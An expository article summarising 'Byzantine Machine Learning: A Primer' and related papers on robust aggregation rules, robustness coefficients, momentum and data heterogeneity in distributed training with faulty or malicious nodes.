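# "Byzantine Machine Learning: A Primer" by Rachid Guerraoui, Nirupam Gupta and Rafael Pinot

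## The survey and the training problem it addresses

Byzantine machine learning studies how to train an accurate model on many computers at once when some of them send wrong or malicious data. Rachid Guerraoui, Nirupam Gupta and Rafael Pinot surveyed the field in *Byzantine Machine Learning: A Primer*, which ACM Computing Surveys published on 18 August 2023 (volume 56, issue 7, 39 pages). The three worked at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, where Guerraoui leads the Distributed Computing Laboratory. Much of the theory described below comes from that laboratory.

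Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that software for distributed training had largely ignored arbitrary failures. Guerraoui and colleagues report that by 2023 researchers had proposed many solutions, most of them built on one classical training method, but that the literature "lacks a unified structure" and general understanding of the principles "remains poor". They therefore judge every solution by three concepts, which they call pillars: breakdown point, robustness and gradient complexity. They aim to use these to show the merits and limits of the best existing methods and to point to future work.

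### Training on many computers

A model is a function with adjustable parameters, here a vector θ of d numbers. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answer is on one example, and training is the search for a θ that makes the average loss over all examples small. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks an example at random, computes the gradient of the loss on that example (the direction in which the loss increases fastest) and moves θ a small step in the opposite direction.

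*Introduction to Robust Machine-Learning* (Pinot and Gupta, 2023), a tutorial at a distributed computing conference, distinguishes three settings in which this work is spread over many machines. A single datacenter may split one massive dataset to share out the computing and storage. Datacenters in different places may train a common model while each keeps its data on site, which is safer. Or the participants may be small devices, each with little computing power and with data quite unlike the others'.

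In all three the basic arrangement is the same. There are n nodes, the computers that hold data and compute updates, and one trusted server that coordinates them. Distributed stochastic gradient descent then runs in rounds:

1. The server sends the current parameters θₜ to every node.
2. Each node i draws an example at random from its own dataset, computes the gradient gᵢ of the loss on that example, and sends gᵢ to the server. The raw data never leave the node.
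3. The server averages the n gradients and updates the parameters:

   θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

4. The server broadcasts θₜ₊₁, and the next round begins.

The number γ is the step size. In a model with a single parameter, if the average gradient is 1 and γ is 0.1, the parameter goes down by 0.1.

Averaging works well as long as every node computes and sends its gradient correctly. A gradient from one random example is only a rough estimate of the gradient over the whole dataset, and averaging the estimates from n nodes cancels much of the error. *Byzantine Machine Learning: A Primer* quotes the textbook result for well-behaved loss functions when all nodes have identical datasets. After T rounds, the gap between the trained model's loss and the best possible loss is proportional to σ²/(nT), where σ² is the gradient variance that comes from sampling. With ten times as many nodes,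 the gap is a tenth as large after the same number of rounds.

### Byzantine nodes

That result assumes that all n nodes follow the procedure on sound data. Pinot and Gupta list four ways a node may fail to do so: software bugs cause errors in its computations, its hardware crashes, its data are poisoned or irrelevant, or an outsider hacks it. *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the NIPS version of Blanchard and colleagues' 2017 paper, adds network asynchrony, meaning that messages do not arrive when they should.

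The field borrows a single worst case from distributed computing instead of modelling each fault separately. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, though some of them are traitors. The loyal generals follow the agreed algorithm, while the traitors "may do anything they wish". The story was meant to draw attention to a problem about unreliable computer components.

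Applied to training, the model allows up to f of the n nodes to be Byzantine, meaning that they can send the server any vector in any round. The other nodes are honest, and nobody knows in advance which nodes are which. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that the Byzantine nodes know the server's method, see the vectors that the honest nodes send, and can coordinate. The server is reliable, and it records a vector of zeros for any node that sends nothing. A method that withstands these worst-case faults also withstands milder ones, though whether real faults are ever this bad is disputed.

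An older remedy for faulty machines in distributed computing is to have all of them carry out the same operations and compare results. Blanchard and colleagues explain why this works poorly for training. If every node must compute its gradient on the same examples, someone has to send those examples to all the nodes, and each node repeats the heavy computation that the system was meant to divide. If the nodes instead vote on an update that one of them proposes, they cannot check that the proposer computed it correctly from real data. Since neither approach suits training, the server has to work with vectors it cannot verify.

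### One node controls the average

Suppose that a model has one parameter and that there are five nodes. Four honest nodes send the gradient 1. If the fifth has merely crashed, the server counts it as 0 and the average is 0.8, so training goes in the right direction a little more slowly. If the fifth is Byzantine and sends −14, the average becomes

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 14) / 5 = −2

and the server moves the parameter the wrong way, twice as far as it should have moved it the right way. There is nothing special about −2. To make the average equal any target u, the Byzantine node multiplies u by five and subtracts the sum of the other gradients. With vectors it does the same in each coordinate.

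Giving the nodes unequal weights does not help. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if the server computes any weighted sum λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ with no weight equal to zero, one Byzantine node can force the result to be any vector U. The node subtracts the others' weighted contributions from U and divides by its own weight. A small weight only means that it must send a larger vector. A weight of zero would exclude it, but the server would have to know which node is Byzantine. A node that cannot see the others' gradients cannot set the result exactly, but it can still ruin the sum by sending an enormous vector.

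Of course, −14 looks odd next to four 1s, and a sensible server might throw it out. Once it does so it is no longer computing a weighted sum with fixed weights. This is the route that most of the field takes: Pinot and Gupta describe the standard approach as replacing the average with a non-linear aggregation rule F, a function that turns the n received vectors into one, so that the update becomes

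θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ)

### What counts as success

Without Byzantine nodes, the aim is to minimize the average loss over all n nodes. With them, this aim no longer makes sense, because a Byzantine node's share of the loss can be anything. Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) call the original goal "vacuous" in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*. One of their examples is a group choosing a place to meet, where each member has a cost of travelling to each possible place. Suppose four people live along a road at kilometres 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the cost is the square of the distance. The best meeting point is their average position, 1.5. If a fifth member falsely claims to live at kilometre 94, the optimum for all five moves to 20. An algorithm that finds this point solves the stated problem exactly, but the point is at least 17 kilometres from every honest member.

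The loss therefore counts honest nodes only. Write Lᵢ(θ) for the average loss of node i on its own data, and Lₕ(θ) for the average of Lᵢ(θ) over the n − f honest nodes. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, define a training algorithm as (f, ε)-resilient if, despite f Byzantine nodes, it outputs parameters θ̂ with

Lₕ(θ̂) − min Lₕ ≤ ε

In words, the trained model's loss on the honest nodes' data is within ε of the best that any parameters could achieve. When the loss counts wrong classifications, ε is the extra fraction of examples that the model gets wrong, as Gupta and Pinot (2023) explain in the second part of the tutorial.

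Other papers use the same name for slightly different conditions, so their values of ε are not comparable. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the term, require the output to lie within distance ε of a point that minimizes the loss. They prefer distance to the gap in loss because multiplying every loss by ten makes the gap ten times larger but leaves the best parameters unchanged. They also require the condition to hold for every group of n − f honest nodes, since the server cannot tell whether there are exactly f Byzantine nodes or fewer. For neural networks and other models whose loss has many local minima, finding the lowest point is too hard to require. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) therefore requires only that the expected squared length of the gradient at the output be at most ε, which means that the algorithm has reached a point where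 the loss is nearly flat.

All of these conditions concern the training data, not how well the model does on new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work in the field had concentrated on training.

### The three measures

The survey's three pillars are how many Byzantine nodes a defence can tolerate, how much damage those nodes still do, and how much computation the defence requires. These definitions follow the related papers and the tutorial.

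A method's **breakdown point** is the fraction of Byzantine nodes at which its guarantee fails. Plain averaging has the worst possible breakdown point, since its guarantee fails with a single Byzantine node, no matter how many nodes are honest. Allouah and colleagues use the term for the problem itself, to mean the fraction beyond which no method has a guarantee.

**Robustness** concerns the error that remains while the number of Byzantine nodes is below the breakdown point. For a whole training algorithm, ε measures this error. For an aggregation rule alone, Pinot and Gupta use a robustness coefficient, κ, where smaller is better. A rule has coefficient κ if, for any n vectors and any n − f of them assumed to be honest, the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of the honest vectors is at most κ times the variance among the honest vectors. The condition must hold for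 every choice of n − f vectors because the server does not know which vectors are honest.

In the five-node example, the four honest gradients all equal 1, so their variance is zero and a rule must return exactly 1 to meet this condition. The average was −2, a squared error of 9. Because κ times zero is zero for any finite κ, averaging cannot meet the condition with any finite κ.

**Gradient complexity** is the number of gradients that the nodes must compute to reach a given error. Without faults, n nodes compute nT gradients over T rounds, so by the textbook result above, reaching an error of ε takes a number of gradients proportional to σ²/ε. Defences can raise this number. A node can average the gradients of b examples, which divides its noise variance by b and makes odd vectors easier to spot, but also multiplies its computation per round by b. Two methods that reach the same ε may therefore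 need very different numbers of gradients, a difference that is not visible in a comparison of robustness alone.

### Why no method tolerates half

The breakdown point cannot exceed one half. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves this with a short symmetry argument. Suppose half the nodes hold data for which the best parameter is −1, and the other half hold data for which it is +1. If the first half is honest, the right answer is −1, and if the second half is honest, it is +1. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which cannot be close to both −1 and +1. The Byzantine nodes can cause this failure by following the procedure faithfully on the wrong data.

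Making random choices does not help the server. The proof requires an output within 1/2 of the right answer with probability at least 2/3. If an algorithm achieved this in both cases, then with probability at least 1/3 its output would be within 1/2 of both −1 and +1, which is impossible. Allowing a larger error does not help either, because the same argument works with −1 and +1 replaced by minus and plus a million.

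The limit in the original Byzantine generals problem is stricter. Lamport and colleagues showed that with ordinary messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so even one traitor among three is too many. A traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. Nodes in the training problem can't send each other conflicting messages in this way, because each node reports to a single trusted server, which sends the same parameters to everyone. They can if there is no server, but Liu and colleagues note that nodes connected directly to one another can imitate the server-based system provided that f is less than n/3.

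A trusted server can tolerate any minority of Byzantine nodes if all honest nodes hold the same data and compute gradients over the whole dataset instead of a sample. The honest nodes then all send the same vector, and Pinot and Gupta point out that the server need only take the vector that more than half the nodes sent. With five nodes, two of them Byzantine, the server always receives three copies of the correct gradient. This simple vote no longer works with sampling, because each honest node sends a slightly different vector and there may be no two alike. If the honest nodes' data differ, the tolerable fraction of Byzantine nodes can fall below one half.

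## Rules for combining the nodes' updates

The best-known aggregation rules fall into three groups. Some treat each coordinate separately, some use only a few of the vectors, and one outputs the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Unlike plain averaging, each limits how far a single extreme vector can pull the result.

### Rules that work on each coordinate

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the first coordinates of all n vectors and finds their middle value, then does the same for the second coordinate, and so on. For the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, it drops the f largest and f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the n − 2f values that remain. Pinot and Gupta illustrate both with five nodes, f = 1 and these vectors:

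(3, 6), (1, 2), (3, 4), (6, 3), (8, 1)

The first coordinates in order are 1, 3, 3, 6, 8 and the second are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, so the median is (3, 3). The trimmed mean is (3 + 3 + 6)/3 = 4 in the first coordinate and (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3 in the second. The ordinary mean is (4.2, 3.2).

Now suppose the last node sends 1000 instead of 8. The first coordinate of the mean rises to 202.6. The other two results do not change, because the node's value is still the largest.

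The point (3, 3) is not one of the five vectors. A coordinate-wise rule can combine values from different nodes, and it can drop a node's value in one coordinate while keeping its value in another.

### Rules that select vectors

Blanchard and colleagues show that choosing the vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others tolerates one Byzantine node but not two. This sum is smallest at the average of all the vectors, so one Byzantine node can shift the average by sending a distant vector while the other sends the new average. Suppose that five honest nodes send 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, one Byzantine node sends 100, and the other sends 18.3. The average of all seven is then 18.3, so the server chooses that value.

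Blanchard and colleagues named **Krum** after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. The server scores each vector by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, so remote vectors don't affect its score, and returns the vector with the lowest score. With the seven numbers above, each score counts three neighbours. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 each score 6 and 18.3 scores about 700, so Krum returns 1, 2 or 3, all of which are honest. Krum can still return a Byzantine vector, but only one that lies close to several honest ones, because at most f − 1 of its neighbours are Byzantine.

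The original rule needs n to be at least 2f + 3. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analyses a slight variant that counts the n − f nearest vectors, including the vector itself, and works for any f below n/2.

In the tutorial's example, the five scores are 22, 28, 12, 18 and 42, so Krum returns (3, 4). This is a single node's gradient and contains all of that node's sampling noise, which averaging over many nodes would reduce.

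**MultiKrum** recovers some of that benefit by averaging the m vectors with the lowest scores. It is the same as Krum when m = 1 and the plain average when m = n, as *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) points out. There is no agreed value of m. That paper uses n − f − 2, while *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) follows the original experiments and uses n − f. In the example, m = n − f = 4 leaves out only (8, 1) and gives (3.25, 3.75).

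In **minimum-diameter averaging**, the server measures the diameter of every possible group of n − f vectors, meaning the largest distance between any two members, and averages the vectors in the group with the smallest diameter. In the example, the group without (8, 1) has a diameter of about 5.1, and every other group of four has a diameter of about 7.1, so the result is again (3.25, 3.75).

Researchers have also combined these operations. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* describes Bulyan, in which the server applies Krum repeatedly until it has selected n − 2f vectors, then takes their trimmed mean. Bulyan requires n to be at least 4f + 3, so at most three of seventeen nodes can be Byzantine.

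### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point v that minimizes the sum of the distances to all n vectors:

‖v − x₁‖ + ‖v − x₂‖ + … + ‖v − xₙ‖

Minimizing the sum of squared distances would give the ordinary average. Without the squares, every vector pulls on v equally strongly at any distance, so a Byzantine node gains almost nothing by sending a vector further away. In the example, the geometric median is about (3.30, 3.85). Changing the 8 to 1000 moves it only to about (3.35, 3.99), because the direction from v to the last vector changes slightly.

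This point has no simple formula, so the server approximates it by starting from a guess and repeatedly taking a weighted average in which distant vectors count for less.

### Results and computing costs

The table lists the results for the five vectors and the order of growth of the server's computation. The orders of growth come from Allouah and colleagues, except the one for the mean. Here d is the number of parameters and δ is the accuracy to which the server computes the geometric median.

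| Rule | Result with (8, 1) | Result with (1000, 1) | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (4.2, 3.2) | (202.6, 3.2) | dn |
| Coordinate-wise median | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | dn |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | dn log n |
| Geometric median | (3.30, 3.85) | (3.35, 3.99) | dn + d/δ² |
| Krum | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | dn² |
| MultiKrum, m = 4 | (3.25, 3.75) | (3.25, 3.75) | dn² |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | (3.25, 3.75) | (3.25, 3.75) | dn² + (number of groups) · n² |

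The computation for all of these rules grows only in proportion to d, which matters because d can reach hundreds of billions. Krum and MultiKrum need the distance between every pair of vectors, so doubling the number of nodes quadruples the work, which is still practical for moderate n. Minimum-diameter averaging is practical only in small systems because the number of groups to check grows much faster. With 17 nodes and f = 4 there are 2,380 groups, but with 50 nodes and f = 10 there are more than ten billion. Blanchard and colleagues considered this rule, judged that it took too much computation, and designed Krum to apply the same idea with less.

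### From a condition on training to a measure of the rule

The example doesn't show which rule is best, because a different attack would give different results. Comparing the rules requires a guarantee that holds for every attack, and the form of that guarantee has changed twice since 2017.

Blanchard and colleagues called their condition (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. It assumes that the honest vectors are independent, unbiased estimates of the true gradient g, and it has two parts. On average, the rule's output F must point in roughly the right direction:

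⟨E[F], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) · ‖g‖² > 0

The left side is the inner product of the expected output with g, and α is an angle below 90 degrees. The output's second, third and fourth moments must also stay within limits set by the moments of an honest gradient, so that the output is not too erratic.

Krum meets this condition only if the gradient noise is small compared with the gradient. σ times a factor that depends on n and f must be less than ‖g‖. When f is a fixed share of n, the bound on this factor grows in proportion to n. Near the end of training, the gradient shrinks but the noise may not, so the guarantee can stop holding. Blanchard and colleagues prove only that the parameters reach a region where the loss is almost flat, and more noise makes that region larger.

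Other researchers proved their rules correct under other assumptions, for instance that the gradients follow a particular kind of distribution. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* argues that such assumptions often fail in practice and that nobody can compare the methods because their assumptions differ. It replaces them with a property of the rule alone: the distance between the output and the average of the honest vectors must be at most λ times the diameter of those vectors. For minimum-diameter averaging, λ is 2f/(n − f), twice the smallest value any rule can have.

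In 2023 Allouah and colleagues replaced the diameter with the variance, which gives the robustness coefficient κ. In symbols, a rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and every set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the average of the vectors in S and the sum runs over S. Pinot and Gupta use the same condition under the name (f, κ)-robust averaging.

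The formula doesn't depend on how the rule works, how the gradients are distributed or how far training has gone, so it can be used to compare a rule that selects vectors with one that sorts coordinates. In the existing proofs about training, the error bound depends on the rule only through κ, so a smaller κ gives a smaller upper bound on the error.

The five vectors illustrate the condition. If (8, 1) is the Byzantine vector, the honest average is (3.25, 3.75) and the honest variance is 5.375. The median's squared error is 0.625, or 0.12 times the variance, and the trimmed mean's is 1.125, or 0.21 times the variance. If (1, 2) is the Byzantine vector instead, the median's ratio rises to 0.55. The trimmed mean's ratio is at most 0.21 whichever vector is Byzantine. A rule's κ must be at least as large as its ratio in all of these cases and for every other possible set of vectors.

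The change from diameter to variance also tightened the guarantees. A single unusual honest vector can double the diameter while barely changing the variance. For a large model with n = 17 and f = 4, the earlier analysis gave the median a λ of 4.7, while the new one implies 2.0.

### The lower bound and the known coefficients

Allouah and colleagues prove that no rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). For example, with n = 17 and f = 4, thirteen nodes might send 0 and four might send 1. If the thirteen are honest, their variance is zero, so the rule must return 0. But the honest nodes could instead be the four that sent 1 and nine of those that sent 0. The honest average is then 4/13, the squared error is 16/169 and the variance is 36/169. κ must be at least the ratio of the error to the variance, which is 4/9, the value of f/(n − 2f) here.

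They also prove upper bounds on κ for four rules. The last two columns of the table apply their formulas to two cases.

| Rule | Proved κ | n = 17, f = 4 | n = 100, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 3.85 | 0.06 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 8.35 | 4.08 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 8.35 | 4.08 |
| Krum (variant) | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 8.67 | 6.06 |
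| Lower bound for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.44 | 0.01 |

As Byzantine nodes become rarer, the trimmed mean's coefficient falls towards zero, but the coefficients of the median, the geometric median and Krum do not. An example shows that this difference comes from the rules themselves, not from weak proofs. Suppose half the honest nodes send −1 and half send +1, so their average is 0. If one Byzantine node also sends +1, that value has a majority, and the median, the geometric median and Krum all return it. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end and stays close to 0. Nearest-neighbour mixing, a step that averages similar vectors before applying the rule, was designed to remove this weakness in the other three rules.

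Allouah and colleagues give no κ for minimum-diameter averaging, but one can be derived from its λ, since the squared diameter of n − f vectors is at most 2(n − f) times their variance. This gives a κ of 8f²/(n − f), or 9.8 for n = 17 and f = 4, which is probably pessimistic because the derivation uses the worst case at both steps.

The comparison depends on whether distances are squared. With squared distances, the errors in separate coordinates add up, so the median's κ does not depend on the number of parameters, d. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) uses unsquared distances. Its bound for the median grows with the square root of d, while its bound for the geometric median does not grow.

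The definition also excludes some rules that limit damage. In centered clipping, the server starts from a guess, shortens every vector's difference from it to at most a radius τ, and averages, so one Byzantine node can move the result by at most τ/n in each step. Yet *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) shows that with a fixed radius the rule has no finite coefficient. If all honest nodes send 0 and the f Byzantine nodes send τ/2, the server shortens nothing and returns fτ/(2n). This error is small, but the definition allows none when the honest vectors have zero variance.

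### MultiKrum and the optimal coefficient

Under the 2023 definition, a rule that is robust with κ = 5 is also robust with κ = 6 or 600, so a published κ may depend more on the proof than on the rule. *Byzantine Machine Learning: MultiKrum and an Optimal Notion of Robustness* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, February 2026) addresses this by defining a rule's κ* as the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance that any vectors and any choice of honest nodes can produce. Any proved κ is then an upper bound on κ*, and the ratio in any example is a lower bound.

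They also give what they call the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. Practitioners had long preferred MultiKrum to Krum because it does better in experiments. Pinot and Gupta's October 2023 tutorial had already listed MultiKrum among the rules that the definition covers, but without a coefficient. *Fixing by Mixing* proves the property only for the Krum variant.

For n = 17 and f = 4, the old and new bounds on κ* are:

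| | Krum, 2023 | Krum, 2026 | MultiKrum with m = 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 8.67 | 8.42 | 5.35 |
| Lower bound | 0.44 | 1.60 | 1.78 |

The lower bound for Krum comes from a case in which eight nodes send 1, nine send 0, and Krum returns 0. If all eight nodes that sent 1 are honest, the honest average is 8/13 and the ratio is 1.6. The median and the geometric median also return 0 in this case, so the same bound applies to them.

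In an example with MultiKrum, four nodes send −1, nine send 0 and four send a number just below 1. The nodes that send −1 have slightly worse scores, so the server drops them and gets an average of about 4/13. If those four nodes were honest and the four near 1 were Byzantine, the correct result would be −4/13, the average of the honest nodes' numbers.

Bareilles and colleagues say that analyses previously thought tight are loose. This is true of the constants, though the correction to Krum's upper bound is only about 3%. Allouah and colleagues had shown that their bounds are tight in order of magnitude, which is still true. They had also proved a separate lower bound for Krum and the two medians, which is 0.86 here, so the improvement on the 0.44 in the table is smaller than it looks.

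The new bounds put Krum's κ* between 1.60 and 8.42 and MultiKrum's between 1.78 and 5.35. Either could be smaller, so the bounds do not prove that MultiKrum is more robust than Krum. MultiKrum has the better guarantee only if m is large enough. With these numbers, its upper bound is lower than Krum's when m is at least 9. Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the two medians.

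### Choosing f in advance

The server must know f to use these rules. It uses f to decide how many values to drop in the trimmed mean, and how many vectors to trust in Krum, MultiKrum and minimum-diameter averaging. But in practice nobody knows how many nodes will fail. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when the operator sets the rule for f̂ Byzantine nodes but there are actually f.

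Underestimating the number of Byzantine nodes can badly distort the result. Suppose two of the five nodes in the tutorial's example send 1000 as their first coordinate, so that the values are 3, 1, 3, 1000 and 1000. A trimmed mean set for one Byzantine node drops the 1 and only one 1000, and returns about 335. Chen and colleagues prove that a rule with a finite coefficient for f̂ Byzantine nodes may have no finite coefficient for f̂ + 1, and that training with such a rule can diverge.

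Overestimating the number of Byzantine nodes does limited harm. The best possible κ is then proportional to f̂/(n − f − f̂), where f̂ is the guess, f is the true number and n is the total number of nodes. With 17 nodes, four of them Byzantine, this expression is 0.44 for the correct guess and 1.6 for the highest possible guess, f̂ = 8. Overestimating does some harm even if every node is honest, because the server discards good data.

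Their experiment shows how unequal the two risks are. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, using 16 nodes and a trimmed mean. Four nodes sent random noise. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would be 10% accurate.

| Honest nodes' data | f̂ = 3 | f̂ = 4 (correct) | f̂ = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | 11.5 | 54.6 | 43.7 |
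| Moderately different | 24.0 | 74.2 | 72.5 |
| Similar | 25.7 | 75.8 | 74.0 |

Underestimating the number of Byzantine nodes by one ruined the model in all three cases. Overestimating it by three lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points unless the nodes' data were very different. With no Byzantine nodes, setting f̂ to 7 instead of 0 lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 77.9% for similar data, but from 65.6% to 43.4% for very different data. Random noise is a crude attack, so we can infer little from these figures about how much a deliberate attacker could lower accuracy.

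The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median do not need f, but using the coordinate-wise median amounts to making the highest possible guess for f. With 17 nodes, a trimmed mean set for eight Byzantine nodes drops the eight highest and eight lowest values in each coordinate and keeps the middle one, which is the median. The resulting loss of accuracy is modest if the nodes' data are similar, so a high guess is then the safer choice. If the data are very different, the loss is large even with a good estimate of f.

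## Gradient noise and differences in data between honest nodes

Because κ multiplies the variance among the honest vectors, even a good rule can make a large error if those vectors are far apart. They differ because each node estimates its gradient from a random sample and the nodes may hold different data. Training methods can remove the lasting error from sampling, but part of the error from differing data is unavoidable.

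### Noise from sampling

Suppose first that all honest nodes hold the same data. For well-behaved losses, Pinot and Gupta give a guarantee for training with a rule of coefficient κ. After T rounds, the gap ε between the trained model's loss and the best possible loss is at most of the order of

σ²/((n − f)T) + κσ²

The term κσ² does not contain T, so longer training does not reduce it. The honest nodes' sampling errors point in random directions and cancel over many rounds, but Byzantine nodes can push in the same direction every round. The server cannot detect this if each push is no larger than the usual spread of the honest gradients.

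Using b examples per node in each round reduces this error to κσ²/b. Pinot and Gupta point out that b must be large for this to work, so the nodes have to compute many more gradients.

Momentum reduces the noise without larger samples, by reusing gradients from earlier rounds. Instead of its latest gradient gₜ, each honest node sends

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

where m₀ = 0 and β is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With β = 0.99, the latest gradient has a weight of 1%, the one before it 0.99%, and so on. If the noise in different rounds is independent, its variance in mₜ settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β) times σ², or about σ²/199. A node without momentum would need about 199 examples per round for the same reduction.

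The drawback is that the node computed the older gradients at older parameters, so mₜ lags behind the current gradient. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* shows that a larger β brings the honest vectors closer to one another but moves their average away from the true gradient. The proof balances the two effects by setting β = √(1 − 24γL), where γ is the step size and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. With a suitable β, the error is of the order of

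(κ + 1/(n − f)) · σ²/T

which shrinks to zero as training continues. Byzantine nodes can still make training slower. With n = 17, f = 4 and the smallest κ that any rule could have, 4/9, the factor in brackets is about seven times the 1/13 that thirteen honest nodes would have on their own. If the constants left out of the two bounds are equal, training needs about seven times as many rounds, and so seven times as many gradients per node. With the trimmed mean's proved κ of 3.85, it needs 51 times as many.

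Pinot and Gupta illustrate the effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with 15 nodes, five of them Byzantine. The Byzantine nodes either changed every label to the next digit or sent the negative of their gradient. In each 800-round run, the server used minimum-diameter averaging, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. Without momentum, accuracy was lower than in a run with no attack. With β = 0.99, it was close to that of the run with no attack. The 2022 paper reports the same outcome for two further attacks. One of them, "a little is enough", adds a small, consistent bias in every round and did serious damage when β was 0. Momentum does not replace a robust rule. On CIFAR-10, one rule that lacks the robustness property did equally badly with β = 0 and β = 0.99.

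Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove that a tighter analysis cannot in general remove the error of order κσ² from training without momentum. For any κ, they construct a training problem and a rule with that coefficient for which such training ends with an error of at least this order. Their rule has the largest error that κ allows, so a particular rule such as the trimmed mean may do better. They also cite an earlier proof that an error of order (f/n)σ² is unavoidable for any method that ignores which node sent which vector. This limit does not apply to training with momentum, because each node's vector then depends on that node's earlier gradients.

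Their experiments test the two sources of variance separately, training on MNIST with 17 honest nodes and no attack. When the nodes held similar data and used one example per round, robust rules did much worse than plain averaging without momentum, but almost as well with it. Momentum made almost no difference when the nodes held very different data and used 64 examples per round, and the robust rules did worse than averaging with or without it.

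### Why differing data make some error unavoidable

Larger samples and momentum bring each vector closer to the sending node's own gradient. They do not help when the honest nodes' own gradients differ, because a Byzantine node can then pass for an honest node with unusual data. In the second part of the tutorial, Gupta and Pinot prove this with two scenarios that look identical to the server.

Suppose 17 nodes, four of them Byzantine, train a model with one parameter θ. Node i has the loss (θ − cᵢ)²/2, so cᵢ is the best value of θ for its data. Nine nodes have cᵢ = 0, four have −13 and four have +13.

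- If the four nodes at +13 are Byzantine, the best parameter for the honest nodes is their average, −4.
- If the four nodes at −13 are Byzantine, it is +4.

The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it returns the same θ. The choice with the smallest worst-case error is θ = 0, where the honest nodes' loss is 8 above its minimum in both cases. This error grows with the distance between the groups, so no method can guarantee a bound on it without a limit on how much the honest nodes' data differ.

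Gupta and Pinot express this limit as a redundancy condition. If any f nodes are left out of any group of n − f, the best parameters for the rest must give the whole group a loss within ε of its minimum. In the example, leaving out the four nodes at −13 moves the best parameter from −4 to 0, which raises the group's loss by 8. Data with this redundancy allow an error of at most 2ε, but the method that achieves it has to compare every group of n − f nodes with all its subgroups of n − 2f. With 17 nodes and f = 4, the server would have to find the best parameters for 2,380 groups and for the 715 subgroups of each.

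Robust rules also make this problem worse in practice. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) tests an attack in which every Byzantine node copies one honest node. The server cannot filter out the copies because they are identical to an honest vector. The experiment used MNIST data and 25 nodes, five of them Byzantine. When the data differed strongly between nodes, accuracy was 93% with plain averaging, 79% with the geometric median, 64% with the coordinate-wise median and 37% with Krum. When the data was similar, all four rules reached at least 90%.

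The rules can fail even when every node is honest, because a rule that discards unusual vectors also discards those from honest nodes that hold rare data. In another test, some digits were much rarer than others and the nodes held different digits. Averaging reached 98.8% accuracy and the coordinate-wise median reached 80.4%. Karimireddy and colleagues explain that the robust rules learned only the two or three most common digits.

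### How differing data lower the breakdown point

The simplest way to limit heterogeneity is to require that the variance among the honest nodes' gradients never exceed a constant, G². Allouah and colleagues show that this condition fails even for linear regression. In their example, two honest nodes have the gradients θ and 0, so the variance is θ²/4, which has no upper limit.

They therefore use a condition called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which lets the variance grow with the average gradient. For every θ,

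(1/|H|) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇Lₕ(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇Lₕ(θ)‖²

The sum runs over the set H of honest nodes, ∇Lᵢ is node i's gradient over its whole dataset, and ∇Lₕ is the average of these gradients. G measures the disagreement that remains at the honest nodes' optimum, where the average gradient is zero. B measures how fast the disagreement can grow as the model moves away from that optimum. In the regression example, the average gradient is θ/2, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

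Under this condition, Allouah and colleagues prove that a training algorithm can be (f, ε)-resilient only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/8μ) · G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

where μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the average loss. The breakdown point is therefore one half only if B = 0. The table applies the result to 17 nodes.

| B² | Breakdown point | Most Byzantine nodes below it | Factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for f = 4 |
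|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.80 |
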